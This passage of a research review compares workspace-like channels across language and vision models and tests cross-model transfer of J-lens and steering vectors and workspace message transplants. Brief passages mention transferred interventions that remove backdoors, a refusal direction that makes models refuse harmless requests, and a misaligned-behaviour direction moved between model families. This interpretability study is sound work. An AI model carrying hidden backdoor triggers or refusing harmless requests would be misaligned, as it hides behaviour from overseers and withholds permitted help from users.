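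*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* compares nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In each, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a connector converts these into a form the language model can take in, and the language model (the decoder) processes them together with the text. The models come from three families: Qwen3-VL with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters; DeepSeek-VL2 in its Tiny, Small and full versions; and Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They differ from Claude in developer, size and mix of training data, but their decoders are still language models.

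The researchers used questions about photographs to fit one lens to the decoder and another to the vision encoder. Because image tokens far outnumber text tokens, they gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight in the decoder lens. They measured effects only on later text positions. Their lens therefore differs somewhat from the one Gurnee and colleagues applied to Claude.

They estimated where the workspace begins and ends by hand. For Qwen and DeepSeek, they looked for changes in the geometry of the J-lens vectors and in the number of dimensions over which the vectors spread. To measure the spread, they centred the vectors and found the smallest number of dimensions that keeps 90% of their total squared length:

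ratio(l) = (dimensions needed at layer l) / (dimensions in the stream)

In Qwen and DeepSeek, as in Claude, this ratio rises sharply near the estimated start of the workspace. In Gemma 3, it stays low through much of the decoder, rising mainly near the output in the 4B and 27B models and hardly at all in the 12B model. Gemma's J-lens vectors also keep a similar geometry over most of the decoder, so there is no clear early boundary.

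For Gemma, the researchers therefore relied more on when readable content appears. One of their measures, Agreement@8, uses 100 questions about images. For each question i, they took the model's most likely next token w_i and checked whether it was among the lens's top eight tokens at layer l, just before the answer:

Agreement@8(l) = (number of questions with w_i in the top eight at layer l) / 100

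In all nine models, agreement was low in early layers and rose mainly within the estimated workspace. Some rise is unavoidable, because the earliest layers have computed little of the answer, while at the final layer the model's most likely token is always among its own top eight. Only the location and shape of the rise are therefore informative. However, the researchers also used agreement to decide where the workspace ends in every model family, and to help decide where it begins in Gemma. They acknowledge that the readings used to set the boundaries cannot independently confirm them.

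The vision encoders had less in common. Their J-lens vectors spread over relatively few dimensions in all nine models, but how the geometry changed from layer to layer differed between models, even within one family. DeepSeek-VL2 Small has a boundary inside its encoder where the geometry changes and the vectors spread out, while Gemma 3 12B has no comparable boundary. Part of the variation could come from the decoders. The encoder lens measures how a small change in the encoder affects the output after passing through the connector and the whole decoder, so two identical encoders attached to different decoders would have different J-lens vectors.

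Some functional tests gave more consistent results. The researchers showed each model 100 scenes with three known objects and asked a separate question about each object without naming it. They counted a layer as successful on a scene only if the lens ranked the right object above the other two for all three questions. Success rose within the estimated workspace in all three families, and rose much less when they replaced the scene with a plain grey image. The models therefore select information from the image according to the question. Results varied more when the lens had to name an object without a question. DeepSeek-VL2 Small did poorly at every layer, and the full version became much less readable in the last few layers.

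Swapping single word vectors worked less well than in Claude. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B was shown the Canadian flag. Swapping its vectors for "Canada" and "Australia" changed the country it named to Australia, but it still gave Ottawa as the capital. In Sonnet 4.5, most country swaps also changed the answers to follow-up questions like this one.

The researchers then replaced a larger part of the activation. They chose a set of J-lens vectors for each country and replaced the activation's values along those directions with the values from a run with the other flag. With 25 vectors per country, the model's answer for the capital changed to Canberra. Across 50 pairs of flags, sets of vectors for about eight forms of the country's name (such as "Canadian") redirected fewer than half of the answers about capitals. Sets of five vectors selected to reconstruct the activation redirected nearly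 all of them.

This suggests that the name of a country captures less of what Qwen3-VL-8B uses when it looks up a capital, although a flag may also evoke a less word-like representation than text does. The success of the five selected vectors is less surprising because they were the best available at reproducing what distinguishes one flag's activation from the others'. They could therefore carry more than the country's identity, although the researchers excluded the names of the capitals.

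In all nine models, adding more vectors to the set improved control over seven kinds of question about a country, such as its currency or continent. When the researchers replaced the country component with the one from a grey image, larger models in every family were more likely to still name the right capital. Larger models apparently have more ways to reach the answer that don't depend on these vectors. The researchers also did the reverse, restoring the country component in a run with a grey image. This succeeded more often in the larger Gemma and DeepSeek models but less often in the larger Qwen models.

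### A test for ignition across architectures

Some researchers have looked for another mark that global workspace theory predicts, the sudden "ignition" of a representation. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measures how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer to the next. At each layer ℓ, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) tries to identify a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Rahbar then fits an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy:

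accuracy(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

The curve rises from y_min to y_max and is halfway up at layer ℓ₀. Its steepness β is the Ignition Index. Rahbar repeats the measurement with degraded inputs, in which some tokens are hidden, replaced or blurred with noise, and averages β over tasks and levels of degradation.

The models come from five families. GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 are ordinary transformers. Huginn is a transformer that runs the same block of layers repeatedly. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information along the text in a running summary instead of using attention. The abstract mentions 11 models and seven tasks, but the description of the experiment lists 12 models and three tasks, so it is unclear exactly which models and tasks the averages cover.

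Ordinary transformers had an average β of 130.0 and the Mamba models 68.7. Huginn reached 111.0 across its layers and 234.8 across repetitions of its block. Probes trained on real labels scored 113.1, compared with 11.8 for shuffled labels, so β responds to real information in the activations. Rahbar predicted that larger models and clearer inputs would produce sharper transitions, but neither did so consistently. The result for clearer inputs is important because ignition in the brain is a response to the strength of a stimulus.

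The size of β is also hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, the curve climbs from 10% to 90% of its rise in 4.39/β layers, which is 0.03 layers for ordinary transformers and 0.06 for Mamba. Probe accuracy can be measured only at whole layers, so these curves would look the same. If the fits treated depth as a fraction of the whole model, the climb would take 3% and 6% of the layers, which is still abrupt. Yet Rahbar describes Mamba's profile as nearly linear. A few extreme fits could cause this mismatch by dominating the averages. Rahbar reports that the gap between the two architectures widens when fits that hit the upper limit on β are left out, so those fits do not create the gap, but the averages are still hard to interpret.

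Even a reliable difference in β would be weak evidence for a workspace-like channel, because the probes detect when information becomes readable, and a layer could make grammar readable all at once without passing it to many other components. Gurnee and colleagues tested something closer to ignition by blending the input vectors of two country names. In Sonnet 4.5, activations in early layers changed gradually with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model they were close to one country or the other. The Ignition Index does not test whether a model settles on one of several competing interpretations in this way.

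### What a matching band leaves open

Two models can have workspace-like bands at the same depth and still arrange their concepts differently, because these measurements compare the layers of a model only with each other. Let G_l be the table of similarities between all the J-lens vectors at layer l of one model. The CKA score between two of its layers depends on the inner product ⟨G_l, G_m⟩, which multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. Now imagine a second model with the same tables, except that the words have traded places in the same way at every layer. If P is the matrix that carries out this exchange, then

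G′_l = P·G_l·Pᵀ

⟨G′_l, G′_m⟩ = ⟨G_l, G_m⟩

The exchange only reorders the products being summed, so every CKA score between layers stays the same. The number of dimensions over which the vectors spread doesn't change either. "France" might be close to "Spain" in the first model and to "carburettor" in the second, yet both models would have identical blocks in the same places. Agreement@8 has the same limitation because it compares each model's intermediate layers with that model's own answer. Real models are unlikely to differ this much, but these measurements could not detect it if they did.

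Some of the resemblance could also come from the lens. Near the end of any transformer, few layers remain to change the activation, so the J-lens vectors necessarily approach the rows of the unembedding. In early layers, an average over many texts may be too crude to detect content that is present. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and a later method gives it some support. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) changed how the lens computes its averages and found some intermediate concepts at earlier layers than the J-lens had shown. Where the band appears to start therefore depends partly on the lens used.

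What a lens can find also depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including ones that mean "what does this mean" and "this sentence". Nanda's team saw these in the lens after ambiguous text, such as a line that could be prose or the start of a poem. Pushing the activations away from them made Qwen less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and wordplay, but removing them had little effect. Nanda considers the finding preliminary because the push may have disrupted the model in other ways. He suspects that English-language models have similar representations but no single token through which the lens could show them. If so, two models could hold the same content in their channels even though the lens shows it in only one.

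## Do separately trained models share the channel's geometry, and can a signal move between them?

Two models can have workspace-like bands at the same depth but place "France" next to different words. Murphy and Brostow, of University College London, therefore compared the J-lens vectors word by word across many models. They call the arrangement of these vectors "J-space", although Gurnee and colleagues use that name only for sums of a few J-lens vectors. They also moved vectors from one model into another to see whether the second model's output changed as predicted.

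### How similar are the angles?

The 23 language models come from five families: Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. All are base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. A fair comparison needs words for which every model has a J-lens vector. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 were single tokens in all five vocabularies and passed further checks, such as having more than three letters. Murphy and Brostow sampled 1,456 of these, from common to rare. They estimated each lens from 256 short passages of Wikipedia text (128 for the largest models). They compared only the 207 pairs of models from different families, because models within a family share training data and a vocabulary.

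For each model and layer, they subtracted the average word vector, computed the cosine between every two word vectors, and compared the resulting tables with debiased CKA. The average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the way through the model. With shuffled word labels, it almost never exceeded 0.002.

Some of this agreement comes from the unembedding, which is the starting point for every J-lens vector. The unembedding vectors alone score 0.64. The J-lens vectors score lower than that in the first layer and higher in late layers. At the last layer the two sets of vectors are identical, so the score returns to 0.64. Agreement is therefore highest before the last layer, on a plateau from 60% to 87% of the network's depth, which lies within the range of Claude's workspace band. Murphy and Brostow also removed from each model's table whatever its unembedding could predict.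 The remainders still agreed, with scores from 0.40 in early layers to 0.54 in late ones, so the intermediate layers add agreement beyond what the unembedding accounts for.

Agreement increases slightly with model size. Within families, the late-layer score rises by about 0.05 for every tenfold increase in size, but most of that rise is below one billion parameters. Gemma 3, which also stood out in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, is an outlier at every size, with scores of 0.66 to 0.71.

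The basic comparison gives every direction equal weight, even if the model's activations hardly ever vary along it. A second version takes real activations into account. For words s and t, it uses

v_sᵀ · Σ · v_t

where Σ describes how activations vary over ordinary text. This is the covariance between two lens readings, so it is high if the readings for "doctor" and "hospital" tend to rise on the same passages. No invertible change of coordinates affects it, not even stretching. On this measure the late-layer score is 0.91, even though the compared models read different passages. It is the best evidence in the study that the models put their J-lens vectors to similar use. But models trained on similar text would agree to some extent anyway on which words belong in the same passages.

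### Moving a word from one model to another

Before moving any vectors between models, Murphy and Brostow checked that each vector works in the model it came from. They added a word's J-lens vector to the activations at nearly all positions of a text and ranked 1,500 candidates for the next word. In 18 of 19 models, at least 92% of the 300 words they tried ranked first when their vectors were added.

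The transfer test used 17 models in four size groups, from about 1 to 13 billion parameters, which gave 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. For each pair, a Procrustes rotation fitted on 6,000 words mapped the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. At mid-depth (53%), the rotated vector ranked its word first among 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the receiving model's own vector. In late layers, it raised the word's log-probability by 17.6 nats, about as much as the receiving model's own vector did (17.3).

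However, a vector could pass this test by pointing roughly towards the right word and otherwise being wrong. Murphy and Brostow therefore also looked at side effects, the changes in all the other words. For a small push towards word s, the score of another word t changes by approximately

(α·ρ/σ) · (v_t · v_s) / ‖v_s‖

where α is the strength of the push, ρ the typical length of an activation and σ the scale of the final normalisation. The whole list of side effects therefore reflects how the vector is placed among all the others.

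Some pushes move every word more than other pushes do, and some words rise whatever the push. Murphy and Brostow correct the raw changes for this by subtracting the average for each push and the average for each word, then adding back the overall average. Suppose a push towards "dog" changes "puppy" by 4 and "carburettor" by 2, and a push towards "engine" changes them by 1 and 3. After the correction, the first pair becomes 1 and −1, and the second becomes −1 and 1. The −1 for "carburettor" under the push towards "dog" means that it rose less than one would expect from the other three changes.

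Murphy and Brostow then compared the side effects of the rotated vector with those of the receiver's own vector over 2,499 other words, using Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the words rank. The correlation was 0.78 at mid-depth and 0.72 in late layers, and zero or slightly below for rotations fitted on shuffled words. The best linear map, which can also stretch and shear, reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved about 92% of the linear map's correlation. When they first evened out the spread of each model's vectors, the rotation's correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77, closing most of the gap. So the models differ mainly in orientation and, to a smaller extent, in how far their vectors spread along different axes.

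A linear map between the unembeddings alone reached 0.68 at both depths, so much of the transfer would be possible using only the models' output vocabularies. The J-lens has a larger advantage further from the output. At 20–33% of the depth, linear maps between J-lens vectors still reached 0.85–0.86 in a set of mid-sized models, while maps between unembeddings fell to 0.44–0.48.

The correlation of 0.78 measures how nearly the rotated vector can replace the receiver's own, since both vectors act in the same receiver and pass through the same later layers. It does not show that the two models respond alike. When Murphy and Brostow pushed each model with its own vector and compared the side effects between models, the correlation was only 0.44 to 0.51. The geometry of the J-lens vectors is therefore more similar across models than the models' responses to a push. The geometry and the responses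 need not match closely, because the formula for side effects is an approximation for small pushes, and these pushes were as large as a typical activation.

It also matters that a rotation works, because J-lens vectors both measure how strongly an activation favours a word and serve as pushes. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the two uses need different rules for moving a vector from model A to model B. A push δ goes through the forward map and becomes M·δ. A reading vector w goes through the transpose of N, the map from B back to A, and becomes Nᵀ·w. For a rotation R, the reverse map is Rᵀ, so both rules multiply the vector by R. Apart from overall scaling, rotations and reflections are the only maps with this property. The same rotated vector can therefore serve both purposes only to the extent that the two models differ by a rotation.

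### Is the match specific to the channel?

Ordinary activations transfer between language models at least as well as J-lens vectors do. Murphy and Brostow represented each word by the model's average activation at the end of text snippets that finish with it, and fitted rotations to these averages instead. The side effects of the transferred vectors correlated with those of the receiver's own vectors at 0.81 using rotations and 0.89 using the best linear map. Pushing each model with its own activation vector also produced side effects that were more similar across models (0.62 to 0.68) than pushing it with its own J-lens vector. The raw activations have a CKA score of 0.76, or 0.88 after clipping extreme values, compared with 0.78 for J-lens vectors. The models therefore share the geometry of their word representations in general, not only that of their J-lens vectors.

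The results at different depths lead to the same conclusion. J-lens vectors transferred as well at 20–33% of the depth as they did deeper, at least with a linear map. If transfer depended on a workspace, we would expect it to work worse before the workspace band begins, which in Claude is at about 38%. The bands in these models may start earlier, but the transfer results don't show where.

The experiments also don't test most of the properties that make a channel workspace-like. They don't measure capacity, since a model that can hold 25 concepts at once and one that can hold 1,000 would get the same CKA score if their word vectors had the same angles. They don't test selectivity, which concerns what the model itself puts into the channel, because the researchers chose what to add and added it at almost every position. Showing broadcast would require evidence that several different operations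 read the same vector, as in the France-to-China swaps in Claude, but in the language-model experiments Murphy and Brostow looked only at next-word probabilities. The experiments show that the models share J-lens geometry, but the models could still differ greatly in how they use it.

### Models that see and draw images

Murphy and Brostow rotated J-lens vectors from language models into several models that work with images, where a match would be more surprising than between two language models.

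| Receiver | Measure | Rotated vector | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, mid-depth | Word ranks first | 95.5% | 91.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Model names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL | Image shows the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| ImageNet classifier | Rise in the class's score | 3.10 nats | 3.68 nats | 13.5 nats |
| Language model, with a vector from a classifier | Rise in the class name's score | 3.11 nats | 3.66 nats | 15.7 nats |

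In Qwen3-VL-2B, they edited the image patches between the vision encoder and the language model. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on photographs of 12 kinds of object. To make Qwen3-VL identify a dog as an elephant, they subtracted a language model's "dog" vector from its "elephant" vector, rotated the difference and added it to the patches. When asked what was in the photograph, Qwen3-VL named the new object 87% of the time. The comparison with the linear map depends on how strongly the difference is added. The table uses the best strength for each map, but at the lower of the two strengths the linear map succeeded 85% of the time and the rotation 72%.

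The effect was local when Murphy and Brostow placed two dog photographs side by side and steered only one half toward a different object. Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, compared with 90% when that half contained a real photograph of the new object. They also asked about properties, such as whether the object was alive or had wheels. When the answers differed for the original and new objects, Qwen3-VL gave the answer for the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering. These questions come closest to testing whether several operations use the same vector, although they all went through the same language model.

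However, the vector also made Qwen3-VL name the new object 26% of the time on plain grey images and 38% of the time on photographs of unrelated objects. Part of the effect is therefore a general tendency to name the object, whatever the picture shows. Rotated word vectors made only from co-occurrence statistics also succeeded in 51% of tests, so information about which words appear together is enough for much of the transfer.

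J-lens vectors have a clearer advantage over ordinary activations here than in text. With rotations fitted on the same 512 words, J-lens vectors succeeded in 80% of tests and activations in 41%. Most of this gap arose because Murphy and Brostow took the activations from cluttered photographs. In a separate comparison with cleanly cropped objects, the figures were 58% and 47%. The J-lens also has a built-in advantage because its vectors for the vision encoder depend partly on the attached language model.

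SDXL generates images from written prompts, using two text encoders to convert each prompt into vectors that guide the output. Murphy and Brostow changed these vectors to make SDXL draw a different object from the one in the prompt, such as a fish instead of a wardrobe. The new object appeared in 55% of images, but in only 26% when they tested a larger set of 229 other classes. Although the output is an image, the transfer is between a language model and a text encoder. Only one side of the match uses J-lens vectors, because the researchers fitted the maps to SDXL's ordinary representations of prompts such as "a photo of a fish".

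### Classifiers that never saw text

The image classifiers, trained on photographs from ImageNet, provide a stricter test because they were never trained on text. Inside such a model, each class has a number instead of a name, but it also has a row of output weights, which the J-lens can trace back to an earlier layer just as it traces a word. Murphy and Brostow matched classes with words only afterwards.

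Across 161 class names that are single tokens in every language model, the average CKA score between the 19 classifiers and the 23 language models was 0.34, less than half the score between language models. For ordinary activations, the average between classifiers and language models was 0.37. Rotations fitted on just under 600 class names and tested on 120 others had a positive effect in both directions for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model.

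A rotated vector from a language model raised the classifier's score for the intended class by 3.1 nats relative to the other classes, multiplying its odds by about 20. The classifier's own vector raised it by 13.5 nats, multiplying the odds by more than 700,000. Measured in nats, the rotated vector has 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector. For vectors moved from the classifier to the language model, the figure is 20%. The best linear map does only slightly better, at 27% and 23%.

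About two-thirds of the effect is shared by related classes. If the target is one breed of dog, the vector raises the scores of other breeds almost as much. The part specific to the target class is about 1 nat, which multiplies its odds by less than three. The target class rose more than any of its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. A language model and an image classifier therefore share broad categories, but only weakly share the distinctions within them. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared nearest neighbours in larger sets of images and captions.

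This is still evidence of a common structure, because the rotation was fitted without the test classes or their close relatives, and rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect. But models could share this structure without sharing a channel. Photographs of dogs look more like photographs of wolves than of teapots, and texts about dogs are also more like texts about wolves. Any two models that learn these similarities would have partly matching geometry, even if they carry the information by different routes.

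Murphy and Brostow repeated the test on eight video classifiers trained to recognise 400 human actions. One is a convolutional network, which processes the video with sliding filters and has no attention. Between classifiers of different designs, rotated vectors made the intended action the top prediction for roughly half to two-thirds of clips on average, compared with at most 0.2% for shuffled actions. The classifiers learned from the same videos and labels, so they are much less independent of each other than a classifier and a language model are. The classifiers' J-lens vectors also matched those of five language models better than chance in all 40 pairs, although this comparison covered only 40 actions. Image models without an output layer for words or classes behaved differently, which is a clue to what causes the resemblance.

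### Earlier transfers between language models

Researchers had moved steering vectors between language models before the J-lens existed. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) used a linear map between two models' word embeddings (the vectors they assign to vocabulary tokens) to transfer a control method learned on one GPT-2 model to other models, with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters work in the 8-billion-parameter version, provided the two models' unembeddings have similar geometry.

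Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* that one linear map could carry steering vectors for several concepts between models. Vectors from smaller models could also control larger ones. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred whole sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Starting from a small model's autoencoder reduced the compute needed to train one for the large model by up to 50%. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* reports that transferred interventions made models refuse harmful requests and removed backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

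Given these studies, many concepts probably have linear counterparts in other models. The studies provide less evidence about geometry than Murphy and Brostow's results because they did not restrict the maps to rotations.

### Why do some transfers fail?

The most systematic answer comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They tested 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, in all 110 ordered pairs. One thing they moved was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. They also moved a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, and used it to choose answers on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. In each case they measured recovery,

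R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

where E_carried is the result with the direction from the other model, E_native the result with the receiver's own direction, and E_0 the result with neither. They then varied the prompts on which they fitted the linear map.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
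| Ordinary questions from nine areas | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts similar to the task's from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| The same ordinary questions, plus prompts from the task itself | 102% | 88% | 98% |

The same two models can appear to share nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on the data used to fit the map between them. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect.

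Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences by coverage. Suppose the rows of X are the source model's activations on the fitting prompts, with their average subtracted, λ is the penalty on large weights, and δ is the direction to carry over. The coverage score is

c = ‖δ·S‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ · XᵀX

S multiplies the component of δ along a direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the total squared variation of the fitting prompts along that direction. Suppose λ = 1 and δ = (0.6, 0.8). If s is 99 along the first axis and 0 along the second, δ·S is (0.594, 0) and the coverage is 0.59. The map drops the second component because the fitting prompts don't vary along that axis. Adding prompts that raise s to 4 along the second axis brings the coverage to 0.87. Across all refusal runs, those with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

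Coverage depends on the form of the prompts as well as their subject. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the map recovered only 16% of the gain on that test, because the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer and the fitting prompts contained only questions. Coverage also explains earlier reports that maps fitted on one subject area fail on others. A map fitted on a single area explained about half of the variance on new prompts from that area, but on the other eight areas it did worse than predicting the average activation.

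The 102% recovery is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. Least squares makes the average error close to zero within any group of fitting prompts that a linear function of the source activations can pick out. If harmful and harmless prompts form two such groups, the map sends the source's average activation for each group close to the receiver's. It therefore maps the difference between the source's two averages, which is its refusal direction, close to the receiver's refusal direction almost automatically. This requires the source model to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, but the two models need not have anything else in common. Armstrong and colleagues note that one can build the receiver's own refusal direction from the same few prompts, but they still take the transfer as evidence of a common mechanism.

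The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence, because those prompts didn't train the map on the distinction between harmful and harmless. Murphy and Brostow got a similar figure with rotations fitted on the activations for 6,000 single words. They used the rotations to transfer vectors for seven personality traits between four instruction-tuned models. The transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving models' own vectors, although the estimate is uncertain (38% to 78%). So a map fitted on data that isn't specific to a behaviour seems to transfer about half of the effect.

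Model size may also matter. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) found that steering across architectures works for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. In Armstrong and colleagues' own experiments, the two smallest receivers, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect. These results may be compatible, because a map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts could work even if the small models' general geometry matched poorly. Murphy and Brostow found that agreement grows up to about one billion parameters, which also fits a moderate effect of size.

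Another apparent failure could be due to the behaviour tested. Armstrong and colleagues report that Syed (2026) carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The direction changed the receiving models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. If almost any disturbance can cause a behaviour, testing that behaviour can't show whether a particular direction transferred. Refusal is a better test because random directions almost never cause it.

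Poor alignment between individual vectors doesn't rule out a causal effect either. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes moving vectors for six emotions between models that process images and text. For pairs involving Ministral-3, the original vectors were almost at right angles, as expected with arbitrary coordinates. A map fitted on neutral faces raised the cosine between image-based vectors to between 0.64 and 0.72, and steering then worked in both directions. Text-based vectors reached only 0.18 to 0.29 after mapping but still had the intended effect. Two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so even 0.2 is a substantial match.

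*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports the most negative results. It is a small study in which AI agents ran the experiments and drafted the text. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one model's activation for a question into another model's activation for the same question. For three pairs of ordinary language models, the translated activation identified the right question among 20 new ones 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. When the receiving model was FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions, the results were no better than chance.

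He then replaced one activation in the receiver with the translated one, let the receiver write freely, and checked whether its text was closest to the original question. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, this succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he used the activation for a different question. It never succeeded for either pair with Mistral-7B as the receiver. Even in the successful trials, the text matched the question only loosely. For example, the activation for a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle. The 30 trials used only 10 questions, three times each, so the one positive result is weaker evidence than it would be with 30 different questions.

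Phi-3 and Mistral are both ordinary decoder-only transformers, although Cárdenas Piepereit's title attributes the differences to architecture. The models also differ in size and in whether they were trained to follow instructions. Murphy and Brostow added a direction for one word at nearly every position and measured the effect on word probabilities, while Cárdenas Piepereit replaced a whole activation at a single position and judged the text that followed. He didn't test Mistral with its own activation for the question, so the failure could mean that the translation was poor, or that replacing one activation at that point has little effect on Mistral even when the activation is correct.

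## Does a channel that looks the same do the same work?

Moving a vector between models shows that the receiving model responds to it, but not what the model normally computes with such information. Suppose one part of a network stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. The network correctly answers "room" when asked "Where is the football?", but fails when researchers cut the channel between the two parts. The channel may have carried the name of the holder, Jeff, which the receiving part looked up in its own memory, or it may have carried the answer itself, which the receiving part repeated. Accuracy and the effect of cutting the channel would be the same in both cases.

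In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu call the look-up *recombination*, because the receiver combines the message with its own knowledge, and the repetition *relay*. Global workspace theory describes recombination, since its specialised processes use what the workspace broadcasts. A receiver can also ignore a message, so finding information in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* notes that a vision-language model can answer a question about an image wrongly even when the information it needs is readable inside it.

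### A message from another input

He and Wu distinguish the three possibilities by transplanting a message. They run the network on one input (the recipient), replace the message from the source part with the one it sent on a different input (the donor), and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The test depends on choosing a donor for which the three possibilities predict different answers.

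In He and Wu's example, the holder of the football in the recipient input is Jeff. His location is the room, and Bill's is the hospital. In the donor input, the holder is Bill, and his location is the kitchen.

| What the receiver does with the donor's message | Facts behind the answer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Recipient's holder (Jeff), recipient's locations | Room |
| Relays it | Donor's holder (Bill), donor's locations | Kitchen |
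| Recombines it | Donor's holder (Bill), recipient's locations | Hospital |

The hybrid answer, "hospital", is correct in neither input. A more common choice of donor would change only the holder and leave everyone's location unchanged. Bill would then be in the hospital in both inputs, so relay and recombination would both predict "hospital". To select their test cases, He and Wu use only the facts, before they see any of the network's outputs.

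The test was checked on small networks trained with designs that fix where the computation happens. In the relay design, the receiver's output stage receives only the source's message, so the source has to compute the answer. In the recombination design, the source sends information about the person, and the receiver uses its own records. With two seeds per design, all four networks answered every question correctly and did much worse without the channel. After the transplant, the relay networks gave the donor's answer and the recombination networks gave the hybrid answer in all 1,024 cases per network.

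### A language model made of separate modules

The main test subject is AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with 6.9 million parameters. It answers questions about small worlds with four objects, four people and four locations. One module reads only who holds what, another reads only who is where, and two more have no memory and merely compete for the workspace. The model computes each token of its answer in four rounds. In each round r, every module e writes a packet p of 640 numbers, and the workspace sends all modules the same weighted mixture:

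b(r+1) = Σ π_e(r) · p_e(r)

The model computes the weights π itself. These weights and the weight of an empty packet add up to 1, so a module can gain influence only at the expense of the others. The broadcast b affects what each module looks up in its own memory in the next round. The output stage can't read the workspace directly, so a message can affect the answer only through what the receiver does with it.

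He and Wu trained four such models, using two datasets and two sets of starting weights for each. They gave the models the right answers but no guidance on what to communicate. On new worlds, the models correctly answered 98% of the questions that require both memories, but only 21–27% with the workspace switched off. Transplanting a single packet produced the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2%), the donor's answer in 20 and the original answer in 15. Without the transplant, the models gave the hybrid answer in 0.4% of cases.

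The design favours this outcome, because the module with access to the holders can't read the locations. He and Wu therefore trained eight more models in which one module could read both memories (the source in four, the receiver in the other four). These models also gave the hybrid answer in 97% of cases. So at least on this task, training leads to recombination even when relay is available.

They also investigated how the message acts on the receiver. It could change which record the receiver looks up, or it could affect the receiver's internal state directly. The look-up depends on query vectors, which the researchers can set separately from the broadcast. The hybrid answer appeared in the following share of cases:

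| | Queries from the normal run | Queries caused by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal broadcast** | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| **Transplanted broadcast** | 0.4% | 97.2% |

Only the queries matter. The message works like a search term that causes the receiver to retrieve Bill's record instead of Jeff's. With queries from a donor in which a third person held the object, the model gave that person's location in 572 of 586 cases, so the queries specify a particular person.

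In the version where one source broadcasts to three receivers, transplanting a single packet made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers in 84% of cases, averaged over two seeds.

### Same design, different division of work

Two further models differ only in their training data. They started from the same weights and saw their training examples in the same order. In both, the source can read the holders and the locations, while the receiver can read only its own records. For one model, He and Wu randomly scrambled the receiver's records in every training question that required both kinds of fact, but kept the right answer unchanged. This made the receiver's memory useless for those questions, so only the source could work out the answer. For the other model, they left the records intact. Both models had intact records during testing.

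| Result on 512 new questions | Records scrambled in training | Records intact in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor that changes only the source's facts: donor's answer | 512 | 512 |
| Donor with three distinct predictions: donor's answer | 512 | 0 |
| Donor with three distinct predictions: hybrid answer | 0 | 512 |

The two models give almost the same results on accuracy, ablation and the ordinary transplant, but the first relays every answer and the second recombines every time. The researchers confirmed this by changing the records of one module at a time. The first model's answers followed the source's copy, and the second model's followed the receiver's memory.

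This is only one pair of models, but in four others a milder difference in the data was also enough. Scrambling the receiver's records in a random quarter of the training questions led to relay in 428 to 512 of 512 cases, across two datasets and two sets of starting weights for each. The models mostly stopped relying on the receiver's memory even though it was reliable in the other three-quarters of the questions.

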